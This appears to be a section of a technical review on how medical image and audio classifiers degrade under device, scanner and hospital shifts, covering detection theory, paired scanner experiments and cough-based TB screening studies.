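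For the same reason, two sets of images can differ a lot even when a detector's flag rate is low. Park and colleagues' detector flagged 10.13% of the near skin images and 5% of the familiar ones, so t is at least 0.05. It could be much higher, and a different detector might reveal that.

A small t for the inputs also doesn't guarantee that the harm is small, because the joint distribution includes the labels too. Suppose a new guideline changes which patients count as having a disease. The images stay the same, so the detector's AUROC stays at 0.5, but some of the classifier's answers are now wrong. Abdelsamea and colleagues call this concept shift and rank it as the most severe kind of shift. A device shift can partly resemble concept shift wherever old and new readings overlap.

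### Testing a batch instead of a single image

A shift that is hard to detect in one image may be obvious in the average of 100. In the worked example, feature 1 has a variance of 5 across all patients, of which 1 comes from variation within each class and 4 from the class averages lying 2 units on either side of 0. Its standard deviation is about 2.24, so the average of 100 images has a standard error of about 0.224. The new device moves that average by 1.5, which is 6.7 standard errors. Even if a monitor tracked the averages of all 100 features, chance alone would rarely move any of them by more than 4 standard errors.

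Chakraborty and colleagues prove the general version for text. If two distributions differ at all, the total variation between batches drawn from them approaches 1 as the batches grow, and the upper limit on AUROC rises with it. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/t², where t is the difference between the distributions, so halving t quadruples the batch needed. Their example is deciding whether a person or a program runs a social-media account, given that an investigator can collect many posts from it. A new stethoscope resembles such an account because it shifts every recording in the same way.

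The proof assumes that the samples are independent and come from one source. Ten images of the same patient carry less information than one image from each of ten patients. Mixing devices also weakens the signal. If only 20 of the 100 images came from the new device, the average would move by 0.3, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A clinic can avoid this by recording which device made each image and computing a separate average for each device.

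An alarm from the batch still does not show what caused it. If the clinic kept its old device but the share of patients with the disease rose from 50% to 87.5%, the average of feature 1 would be 0.875 × 2 − 0.125 × 2, again 1.5. The classifier's error would still be 2.3%, because the readings within each class would not have changed. The same average could therefore occur with 15 wrong answers in every 100 or with about 2.

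In this example, the variance of the readings would distinguish the two explanations. A new device leaves it at 5, whereas the rise in prevalence lowers it to 2.75, and 100 images are enough to detect the difference. This works because the two classes are well separated and the device shifts every reading equally. With real data, it is safer to obtain correct diagnoses for a sample of the new images.

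### Predicting the error from unlabelled data

Total variation has a practical drawback, which is that nobody can estimate it reliably from a limited sample of complicated data such as images. It also counts every difference between two sets of images, including differences that could never affect the classifier. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a measure tied to the kind of classifier in use. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for a classifier with two classes is

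new error ≤ familiar error + d/2 + λ.

The term d/2 is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the chosen kind, between how often the two disagree on familiar data and how often they disagree on new data. Calculating it doesn't require diagnoses from the new device. In practice, researchers can approximate this kind of measure by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it does, the more the two sets differ. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one classifier of the chosen kind can achieve on the two sets.

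In the worked example, suppose the classifier can be any threshold on feature 1. The familiar error is 2.3% and d/2 is 27.4%. The best compromise threshold is 0.75, halfway between the ideal thresholds for the two devices. It misclassifies 5.4% of cases on each device, so λ is 10.9%. These three terms add up to a bound of about 41%, compared with a true error of 15%. The bound based on total variation would be more than 90%.

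The bound is useful when d and λ are both small, because the classifier then cannot do much worse on the new device than on the old one. When the bound is large, the classifier may still work well. The greater difficulty is that λ cannot be estimated without correct diagnoses for images from the new device. If the same reading means something different on the new device, λ may be large without any sign of it in the unlabelled images. The bound also applies to average error over a population, so it does not help a detector decide about one patient.

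### Learning to detect without seeing the shift

The limits based on total variation apply even when a detector's designers know both distributions. Most detectors learn only from familiar data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when such data are enough. They call detection learnable if one method approaches the best possible performance for every shift under consideration as the amount of familiar data grows.

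"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that, under broad conditions, a model cannot learn to detect shifted inputs when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose the same image could belong to either group. Accepting it is right if it is familiar and wrong if it is shifted, so the best choice depends on how often each case occurs. This can't be estimated from the training data, however many familiar images are added, because the data contain no shifted inputs.

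Even without the overlap, a detector may still be unable to identify where the familiar region ends. Fang and colleagues do find favourable cases, including images that clearly differ from the training set in both label and style, such as a photograph of a car given to a skin classifier. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere. In the worked example, for instance, the relative Mahalanobis distance improves detection of the device shift but no longer detects the input with the displaced feature.

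The theorems do not directly cover a change of device, because in them a shifted input is one whose correct label is absent from training. The overlap argument probably still applies, since it depends on the inputs. But the classifier might still correctly diagnose an input from a new device, so rejecting it is no longer clearly the right response.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a definition that ignores diagnostic labels and give differences in hospital protocols as an example of a shift. They confirm that a lack of overlap between the familiar and shifted regions does not guarantee that detection can be learned, but a minimum gap between them does. If the gap is known to exceed some distance, the detector can accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept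 a shifted input, and with enough training examples it will wrongly reject very few familiar ones.

Developers may be unable to set an upper limit in advance on how many training examples they need, unless the familiar region is also bounded in size. With many features the number could be enormous, because the examples have to cover the whole region. A small device shift may also leave no gap between old and new readings. In the worked example, every reading from the new device could also have come from the old one, so Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantee does not apply. They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because benchmark data have favourable properties that the worst-case theorems leave out.

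### From detection rates to expected harm

How many wrong diagnoses a shift causes depends on three quantities: how often shifted inputs arrive, what share of them the detector fails to flag, and how often the classifier is wrong on those. Multiplying them gives

expected unflagged errors = number of inputs × share unflagged × error rate.

Suppose a skin clinic receives 200 images from a new camera and 20 unrelated photographs. With Park and colleagues' Mahalanobis results, the detector fails to flag 89.87% of the camera images, and the classifier is wrong on 26% of them. The expected number of unflagged errors is 200 × 0.8987 × 0.26, or about 47. For the unrelated photographs, every diagnosis is wrong but only 0.17% go unflagged, so the expected number is 20 × 0.0017 × 1, or about 0.03. At these rates, the clinic would need more than 27,000 unrelated photographs to produce as many unflagged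 errors as the 200 camera images.

The figure of 47 is based on the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be flagged. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 32 to 52. The strangest images are not necessarily the ones the classifier gets wrong. In the worked example, a healthy person whose reading crosses the threshold has moved towards the diseased average, so the image looks like an ordinary case of disease. A person with the disease moves away from both averages and still gets the right diagnosis. On average, the misclassified images are slightly closer to their nearest class average than the correctly classified ones.

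The result depends heavily on the detector. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 98% of the near tremor set, so 200 such inputs would leave only about 3 unflagged errors. With no detector, the skin clinic would have 52 wrong diagnoses from the new camera and 20 from the unrelated photographs. The new camera would cause more errors only because the clinic receives more images from it, since each unrelated photograph is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

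An unflagged far input is certain to receive a wrong diagnosis, while an unflagged image from the new camera has about a 26% chance of one. The formula counts all errors equally, but a diagnosis of melanoma for a photograph of a car is unlikely to hurt anyone, because a person who looks at the photograph can see that the diagnosis is absurd. A missed melanoma in a clear image from a new camera gives the patient and the doctor no such warning.

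## Imaging experiments: a different scanner, a different hospital

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue on glass slides, which a scanner can turn into digital images. The same slide can go through several scanners, but researchers can't X-ray a patient five times to compare machines, so the paired designs described here all use slides. In these experiments, changing only the scanner could change a model's output, and the effect on performance ranged from almost nothing to a loss of more than half. Comparisons between manufacturers or hospitals often find large falls in performance too, but the patients differ as well as the equipment, and sometimes the labels also differ.

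### The same tissue on five scanners

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners from four manufacturers. They took ten regions from each slide and matched them across the scanners, which gave 480 tissue samples and 2,400 images. The five images of each sample share the same patient, tissue and staining, so any difference between them comes from the scanner, its software or small errors in alignment.

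Ryu and colleagues first ran the images through a network trained on everyday photographs and plotted the resulting features. Images from different scanners overlapped so much that the scanners seemed alike. They then measured how far each image's features lay from those of the same tissue on one reference scanner, and the scanners separated clearly. Variation in the tissue had hidden the differences between scanners. A detector that scores one image at a time has a similar problem, because it can't compare the image with a scan of the same tissue from a familiar scanner.

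To see whether the differences affect a model's output, they trained a network on images from only two of the five scanners to outline cancer and the tissue around it. They used the Dice score to compare its outlines of the same tissue on different scanners. The score is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 100%. The average over the ten pairs of scanners was 84.9%, and the worst pair scored 75.6%.

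These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If two outlines differ, the score doesn't show which is wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake on every scanner scores 100%. The figures still show that a patient's result can depend on which scanner the hospital uses.

Ryu and colleagues also tested a remedy called SimCons, which alters the colours and textures of an image during training and penalises the network if its outlines change. The best version raised average agreement to 90.3% and agreement for the worst pair to 85.4%. Accuracy on a separate test set with hand-drawn outlines also rose, from a Dice score of 80.0% to 82.1%. Too large a penalty made the outlines less accurate, because a network can be perfectly consistent by giving the same output for every image.

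### Foundation models for pathology

A foundation model for pathology is a large network pre-trained on a broad collection of slides. Developers usually leave it unchanged and train a small classifier on its features. The broad training could in principle make those features insensitive to the choice of scanner.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, tested five pathology foundation models on 323 lung-cancer specimens, each scanned on six devices. For each model, they trained a classifier on 1,144 public slides to predict whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. On average over 224 held-out specimens, the standard deviation of a specimen's raw scores across the six scanners was 32% to 45% of the size of their mean, depending on the model.

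The measure divides by a specimen's mean score, so it can exaggerate disagreement when that mean is close to zero. However, specimens with scores near zero are also borderline cases, where a small change can reverse the prediction. Carloni and colleagues do not report accuracy for each scanner, so their results show inconsistency but not a fall in accuracy.

Their remedy, ScanGen, adds a small network between the foundation model and the classifier. Training makes the features of the same specimen more similar across scanners, and those of different specimens on the same scanner less similar. Variation between scanners fell by 8% to 69% in all five models, and ROC-AUC rose slightly.

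| Foundation model | Variation between scanners, without ScanGen | With ScanGen | ROC-AUC, without ScanGen | With ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Gigapath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

Carloni and colleagues trained ScanGen on all six of the scanners in this test, so the table doesn't show how well it would work on a seventh. When they trained it on only three, variation across all six still fell by 27%. A pair of similar scanners from one manufacturer appeared most often in the least successful combinations.

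Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ROC-AUC directly in a larger paired study, *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five devices, and tested 13 foundation models and an older network trained on everyday photographs. They trained the classifiers on public slides to predict tumour grade and three routine markers used to choose treatment.

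ROC-AUC stayed largely the same from scanner to scanner, but calibration changed. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out to be positive. On some scanners the probabilities shifted systematically, so a threshold chosen on one scanner may be wrong for another, as with the invented stethoscope. None of a model's size, age or amount of training data reliably predicted its robustness. Models trained on images paired with text seemed less sensitive to the scanner but were not among the most accurate.

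*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It plots one model's features separately for each scanner, and the clouds of points have similar shapes but lie in different places. The scanner seems to add a nearly constant offset to the features, like the device in the worked example that added 1.5 to feature 1. The paper also fine-tunes the foundation models themselves and tests them on SCORPION by searching for the same tissue among scans from other devices. Fine-tuning raised a measure of search quality, where 1 is perfect, from 0.91 to about 0.99.

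*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar method, SPECTRA, in full. SPECTRA's training images come from PLISM, a public dataset of 46 tissue types with 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. The model learns to match a piece of tissue from one scan to the same place in another scan, choosing from 900 candidates. All the candidates share one scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner doesn't help.

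The researchers applied SPECTRA to seven foundation models and kept two scanners and three stains out of training. In tests involving those scanners and stains, the models had to find the matching tissue among 256 candidates. Across scanners, they succeeded in 75% to 98% of searches before training, and all seven succeeded in more than 99% afterwards. Searches across stains were harder, with success rates of 56% to 83% before training and 88% to 93% after. The tissue had appeared in training, so the results cover new scanners and stains but not new patients.

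Average ROC-AUC on 38 other slide-classification tasks improved for every model, but calibration worsened for several. SPECTRA therefore makes features less dependent on the scanner without reliably fixing the probabilities, which were the main problem in Thiringer and colleagues' study.

### Accuracy on a second scanner

Other paired experiments measure whether the model's answers are correct on each scanner. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026) used Atypia14, a collection of breast-cancer images in which the same tissue was scanned on both an Aperio and a Hamamatsu scanner. They trained models only on the Aperio images to grade how abnormal the cell nuclei look (low, moderate or severe).

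The paper reports F1 for each grade. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 if both are perfect. The best colour model on the Aperio images was VGG19. Its F1 for moderate abnormality fell from 0.71 on those images to 0.39 on the Hamamatsu images, and its F1 for severe abnormality fell from 0.44 to 0.14.

| Grade | Test images | Colour model, Aperio | Colour model, Hamamatsu | Greyscale model, Aperio | Greyscale model, Hamamatsu |
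|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 60 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Severe | 22 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

By the paper's counts, the colour model graded 41 of the 120 Hamamatsu images correctly, or 34%. Guessing among the three grades would give about the same score, and always answering "moderate" would have given 50%. ROC-AUC also fell from 0.67 to 0.55, so new thresholds would probably not have recovered most of the loss.

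The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. There were only about 300 original training images, and the model was weak even on the familiar scanner. Srisermphoak and colleagues left out the random colour changes that developers often add during training, because they wanted to measure the effect of colour. They also chose VGG19 because it did best on the Aperio test images, so its Aperio score may be partly due to luck. The two other colour networks had an F1 of only 0.08 for severe abnormality on the Aperio scanner, so that score could not fall much. For moderate abnormality, one network's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.53 and the other's from 0.71 to 0.11.

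The proposed remedy is to remove colour from the image before the model processes it. The best greyscale version, which used a conversion method the same group had developed, found 14 of the 22 severe cases on the Hamamatsu scanner, compared with 3 for the colour model. But its F1 of 0.45 implies that it labelled about 40 images as severe, most of them wrongly. Overall, it graded 46 images correctly, only five more than the colour model.

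Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance*, tried to separate the scanner's effect from other differences between laboratories. They trained a network on 582 slides to detect prostate cancer. Its ROC-AUC was 0.98 in cross-validation, but 0.92 and 0.83 on two independent sets of 85 and 50 slides. They then rescanned both sets on the scanner used for the training slides. If the scanner alone had caused the drop, rescanning should have reversed it.

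On the first set, rescanning changed the ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.91. On the second, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.83 to 0.88, recovering about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap presumably came from staining, tissue preparation and differences between patients. The second set has only 50 slides, so the uncertainty on each figure is about as large as the improvement.

Correcting the colours of the original scans raised the ROC-AUC to 0.96 on the first set but lowered it to 0.81 on the second. A cycle-GAN, which learns to redraw images from one source in the style of another, including their sharpness, raised the two figures to 0.98 and 0.97. These results are better than those from rescanning, so the cycle-GAN must have corrected for more than the change of scanner, probably including differences in staining.

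### Paired tests with small differences

In several paired tests, the scanner hardly affected performance. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, predicted EGFR mutations, the same task as Carloni and colleagues. They trained on 5,174 slides from one New York hospital and tested on slides from another, rescanning the test slides on two more devices. ROC-AUC was 0.870 on the original Philips scanner, 0.877 on an Aperio and 0.884 on a Pramana. Some slides failed to scan, so the three sets differ slightly.

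The scores of individual slides varied more than these figures suggest. Among the 224 slides scanned on all three devices, the correlation between scores was 0.94 for Aperio and Pramana, but only 0.83 between Philips and either of the other two. Campanella and colleagues intend patients to skip a rapid genetic test if the model's score is above one cut-off or below another. A shift in scores could therefore change which patients have the test even if ROC-AUC stays the same.

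*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the grades that models gave the same prostate slides on three scanners. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. One model built for the task scored 0.956, and two that used foundation models scored 0.905 and 0.929. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the others differed by one grade. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a model that outlines tumours had an average Dice score between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners.

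The choice of foundation model also matters. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* scanned eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses, sarcomas and conditions that resemble them, on three devices. Classifiers trained on Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech scans and tested on Aperio scans became noticeably less accurate with four of the foundation models, but stayed consistently accurate with two others, TITAN and UNI-v2.

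A large and varied training set probably helps explain the small differences, whereas the Atypia14 models learned from a few hundred images from one scanner. But none of these experiments varies only the size of the training set, and Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation between size and robustness among foundation models.

Training a network on images from a scanner doesn't guarantee that it will perform well on that scanner. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), networks that outlined tumours performed very differently across scanners, and training on several scanners did not fully close the gap. All of them did worst on the same scanner, even though every training set included it. Some devices may produce images that are harder to use for a given task, so poor results on a device don't always mean that it is unfamiliar.

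### Different manufacturers, different patients

Outside pathology, researchers usually have to compare different patients on different machines. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) did this for 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner. Performance fell in all but three. The average drop was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. The paper suggests that MRI was affected most because the appearance of an MRI scan depends more on settings that vary between scanners.

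In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained models to find dividing cells, which pathologists count when they grade a tumour. The images came from slides of 200 breast tumours, scanned on four scanners. Models had an average F1 of 0.683 on images from the scanner they were trained on and 0.325 on images from a different scanner. No slide was scanned on more than one scanner, so some of this gap could come from differences between the tumours. Following Ben-David and colleagues' theory, Aubreville also measured how easily a classifier could tell the scanners' images apart, but this measure did not reflect the falls in F1.

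Large drops in model performance also occur in mammography. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, studied images of about 10,000 women from British breast screening. The models predicted whether a woman was in the top quarter for breast density, which raises the risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see. None of the women had cancer, so the study does not measure cancer detection.

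A model trained on Hologic images had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on other women's Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images, and 0.56 on General Electric (GE) images, which is close to guessing. A model trained on GE images scored 0.97 on GE images but only 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two makes. Hickman and colleagues trained five more models on Hologic images from separate groups of women. All five scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images, so chance differences between training sets can't explain the drops on other makes.

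Differences between the women are also unlikely to explain the worst result. Women with Hologic and GE images had almost the same average age (59.7 and 59.4) and similar breast density. Women with Siemens images were older and had denser breasts, yet the Hologic model did much better on their images. The labels are a weaker point because they came from software that calculates density from the images, so they might also depend on the manufacturer.

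Hologic and Siemens machines use the same kind of detector, with 70-micrometre pixels, whereas GE machines use another kind, with 100-micrometre pixels. This difference could explain the Hologic model's results, but so could the software, because each manufacturer processes its images with its own. Hickman and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

They also trained a model on an equal mixture of the three makes, without increasing the number of women. This model did best overall, with an estimated 96% probability of being better than the GE model and 75% of being better than the Hologic model. It did about as well as the Hologic model on Hologic images, but the GE model was better on GE images.

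### Studies across hospitals

Three older studies helped establish that medical models can fail on data unlike the data they were built on. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, to decide how urgently a patient needs an eye specialist. One network maps the tissues in the scan, and a second uses the map to recommend a referral. The system made many more errors on scans from another manufacturer's device. Retraining only the first network on scans from that device restored the system's performance, which suggests that the device had changed how tissue looked in the scans but not how the tissue map related to the right referral.

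In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) compared X-rays from three hospital systems. Their networks did worse at an outside hospital in some comparisons but not all. A network could also identify which hospital an image came from with almost perfect accuracy. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in the others', so a network could use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the X-ray machines, because patients, prevalence and labels also differed between hospitals.

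Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) made a standard test from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, as part of their benchmark *WILDS*. A model learns to recognise tumour tissue at some of the hospitals and is tested at another. Models trained in the ordinary way were much less accurate at the new hospital. Ryu and colleagues point out that Camelyon17 has no matched scans of the same tissue from two scanners, so it can't be used to check whether a model gives the same answer for both.

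Later work has examined whether foundation models still represent the hospital in their features. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced ways to measure this, including a robustness index. The index uses two counts from the images whose features are most similar to a given image's: the number with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and the number with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. It equals the first count divided by the sum of the two, so a value of 1 means that similarity reflects the disease and not the hospital.

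Before SPECTRA training, the seven foundation models averaged between 0.47 and 0.86 on this index across three collections that included Camelyon slides. Afterwards, they averaged between 0.84 and 0.91, with the largest gains on the Camelyon slides. The researchers had used the same index to decide when to stop training, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. Accuracy, measured by giving each image the diagnosis of its most similar neighbours, hardly changed, so features that depend less on the hospital are not necessarily better for diagnosis.

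Srisermphoak and colleagues tested the same greyscale idea across hospitals. They trained models to detect cancer in prostate slides from Stockholm's Karolinska Institute, then tested them on images from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The ROC-AUC of the VGG19 colour model fell from 0.78 to 0.38, worse than guessing, and it detected only 6% of the cancerous images. The Swin-B colour model fell from 0.77 to 0.61, but its best greyscale version rose from 0.78 on the Stockholm slides to 0.87 on the Dutch images.

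Unfamiliar input rarely improves a model's performance, so the Dutch images may have been easier to classify. If so, the fall in the colour models' scores understates the harm from the change of hospital. The comparison between colour and greyscale is more reliable because both versions of Swin-B classified the same 534 Dutch images.

### Blood cells from four sources

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 networks on images of white blood cells. Some had been pre-trained on images of blood cells, some on tissue slides and some on everyday photographs. The researchers left the networks unchanged and trained a simple classifier on each one's features to recognise five cell types. They trained the classifiers on images from one public collection, then tested them on held-out cells from that collection and on cells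 from three others. The images in one of those collections were taken with a smartphone attached to a microscope.

Macro-F1, the average F1 over the five cell types, was between 0.98 and 0.997 on the familiar source and between 0.248 and 0.704 on the other three. The paper summarises the falls as 34% to 72%, but the individual scores in its main table give a range of 29% to 75%. The classifier that used DinoBloom-L, a blood-cell network, did best on the familiar source but came tenth of 15 on one of the others.

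The patients, staining, preparation and laboratory changed along with the microscope, so these results don't show that the microscope caused the drops in score. The scores on familiar data may also be too high, because some patients' cells could have been in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 weights each cell type equally, so differences in how common the types are have less effect on the scores.

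DinoBloom's pre-training included images from all three new sources, yet classifiers that used it still failed on them. On one source, the classifier using DinoBloom-B recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and labelled 57% as neutrophils, the most common type of white blood cell. With features from DINOv2-B, a general-purpose network, the classifier recognised 82% of the same lymphocytes. Pre-training on a device's images may not help much if the final classifier is trained on images from another device.

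A possible explanation is that the networks confuse marks of the source with marks of the cell type. Sharma and Tapadiva tested this on 11 of the networks. A simple classifier could identify the source from the networks' features with 99.7% accuracy on average, even when every source contained the same mix of cells. Accuracy was lower for cell type, at 89.1%.

They then measured how much the features that separate cell types overlap with the three main directions that separate the sources. The overlap was small, between 3% and 16%, and barely correlated with how far each network's performance fell (rank correlation −0.03). If shortcuts were the main cause, the networks with the most overlap should have had the largest drops.

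This result counts against a simple shortcut account, but not decisively, because it comes from only 11 networks. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.6 to 0.6, so a moderate relation is still possible. A stronger reason to doubt the account here is that every image used to train the final classifiers came from the same source, so the marks of that source were the same for every cell type and could not have helped to predict cell type.

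The source still affected the classifiers. Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three source directions from the features and retrained the classifiers, which raised average macro-F1 on the new sources by 0.063 without lowering it on the familiar one. The gain was as high as 0.145 for some general-purpose networks but only 0.01 to 0.05 for DinoBloom, so most of DinoBloom's failure must have another cause.

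A small overlap can do harm if the shift is large. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to a feature that varies by about 1 unit on the familiar source. The feature changes the score by only 0.1, which rarely affects the answer. If a new microscope shifts the feature by 30 units, the score changes by 3, and many answers may change. A small weight is enough to cause this, even if the classifier doesn't use the feature as a shortcut, and the training images provided little reason to make that weight exactly zero.

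If the new source mainly adds an offset, subtracting the average of a batch of new images should help. This helped when the batch contained a balanced mix of cells, but lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 with realistic mixes. Real blood samples consist mostly of neutrophils, so the average reflects the mix of classes as well as the device, as in the worked example. Subtracting it therefore removes part of the difference between cell types.

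Sharma and Tapadiva's remedy uses the classifier's own guesses to sort the new cells into types, averages each type separately, and gives each type equal weight. This raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.059, which is small compared with the original drops, and it helped in all 18 combinations of source and cell mix. But when they looked at each network separately, it made results worse in 29 of 270 cases, mostly for very uneven mixes.

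The classifiers were badly overconfident on the new sources too. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on the familiar source and 35 points on the new ones. A standard correction fitted on familiar images reduced the gap only to 32 points, because confidence on those images already closely matched accuracy. Fitting the same correction on labelled images from the new source reduced it to 7 points, but a laboratory would first need an expert to label some of its own cells.

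## Audio experiments: a different microphone, a different dataset

A paired design is easier to arrange in audio than in X-ray imaging because several devices can record the same cough at once. Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, used this design to test models that screen for tuberculosis. A model trained on one device generally did worse on recordings from another. Performance often dropped more when models were tested on another group's dataset, but the patients, the diagnostic criteria and the way people coughed also differed there. Most other audio studies change the whole dataset at once, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from the microphone.

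### How recording equipment alters a sound

A microphone's frequency response is how strongly it picks up each frequency. Many audio models work from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, usually on a logarithmic scale. The microphone multiplies the energy at each frequency by a roughly fixed factor, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into an addition. If one microphone picks up half as much energy at 4,000 hertz (Hz) as another, the 4,000 Hz row of its spectrogram is lower by the same amount throughout the recording. This is like the device in the worked example that added 1.5 to one feature. Developers who know the offset can subtract it.

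A recording can only capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate, the number of measurements stored per second. *Sound-Dr* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives sampling rates of 44,100 Hz for Coswara and 22,050 Hz for COUGHVID, two public collections that include coughs. COUGHVID recordings therefore contain nothing above 11,025 Hz, and a network could tell the collections apart by the empty top of the spectrogram. Resampling every recording to 16,000 Hz removes this difference, but any differences below 8,000 Hz remain.

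Phones also process sound before storing it. Automatic gain control turns quiet sounds up and loud sounds down, which can shrink the difference in loudness between a cough and the breath after it. Noise suppression removes what the software treats as background, often a steady hiss, so it may also remove breathing, which can sound like a hiss. File compression discards details that listeners are unlikely to notice but a classifier might use. The effect of all three depends on the sound, so no fixed offset can undo them. Zhang and colleagues add that the microphones and signal processing in consumer phones are undocumented.

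Placement can also affect a recording. *Can audio recordings be used to detect leaks and coughs* (2025) describes software for detecting coughs in phone recordings of patients using a machine that helps them clear their lungs. The software recognises a cough partly by a burst of energy across all frequencies. According to the paper, placing the phone or machine in a corner would exaggerate low frequencies, which could hide the burst. The software also subtracts the machine's noise on the assumption that the noise is steady, but some machines have motors that make a rhythmic sound.

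The software found 15 of the 39 coughs overall. It found 14 of the 16 recorded with one model of machine but only one of the 23 recorded with other machines. The patients recorded with that model also coughed more forcefully, which may explain part of the difference.

### The same coughs on four devices

Zhang and colleagues' paired recordings came from clinics in Zambia. Participants produced three single coughs and one run of coughs on request, often in front of four devices at once: a professional audio recorder, a Google Pixel 3a, a Samsung Galaxy A12 and a Samsung Galaxy A22. A neural network estimated the probability of tuberculosis (TB) from each cough, and a person's score was the median over all their coughs. No participant appeared in both the training and test sets, even on different devices.

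The researchers first trained each model on recordings from a single device. ROC-AUC was generally lower on the other three devices than on new people recorded with the training device, and the size of the drop varied. The Galaxy A22 was the best device to train on.

Zhang and colleagues then trained on three devices and tested on the fourth. When the audio recorder was the test device, models trained on a single phone scored 0.675 (Pixel), 0.655 (Galaxy A12) and 0.725 (Galaxy A22). Training on all three phones raised the score to 0.732. The advantage persisted when they cut the mixed training set to the size of a single phone's, so it came from the variety of devices, not from the number of recordings.

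The gain from mixing phones is 0.047 over the average single phone but 0.007 over the Galaxy A22, so a team that already had Galaxy A22 recordings would have gained almost nothing by adding the other two phones. But developers don't usually know in advance which phone will transfer best, and a mixed set avoids the risk of training only on one that transfers poorly, such as the Galaxy A12.

The sample is also small. The paper's table of datasets implies that the recorder was used on 210 people, about 34 of whom had TB. At that size, the standard error of a ROC-AUC near 0.73 is about 0.05. Testing the models on the same people makes the estimated difference between them more precise, but a difference of 0.007 is still too small to distinguish from zero. The paper also reports inconsistent sample sizes for the phones. The main text gives between 628 and 642 people for each phone, while the table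 adds up to between 316 and 323.

This experiment nearly isolates the effect of the microphone, but not everyone was recorded on every device, and the four devices were in slightly different positions. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that recordings from a phone made better training data than those from the professional recorder, which should have a flatter frequency response. However, the recorder's data came from about a third fewer people, which could explain at least part of the result.

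Zhang and colleagues also compared the paired recordings that different devices had made of the same session and found a few labelled with the wrong person. Such errors could have put one person's coughs in both the training and test sets.

### From one collection of coughs to another

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on one TB dataset and tested them on others. Besides the Zambian recordings, they used CODA, a collection of coughs recorded on Android phones in seven countries, and TBscreen, which was recorded in Nairobi with three microphones running at once. TBscreen contains both natural ("passive") coughs and coughs made on request ("forced"). For CODA, they trained only on recordings from Vietnam, Madagascar and Tanzania, where a single phone model was used throughout.

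| Training data | ROC-AUC on new people in the same dataset | ROC-AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia (phones) | 0.76 | 0.74 on TBscreen forced coughs, 0.72 on the Zambian audio recorder, 0.63 on TBscreen passive coughs, 0.58 on CODA |
| TBscreen passive coughs | 0.73 | below 0.6 |
| CODA | 0.64 | below 0.6 |

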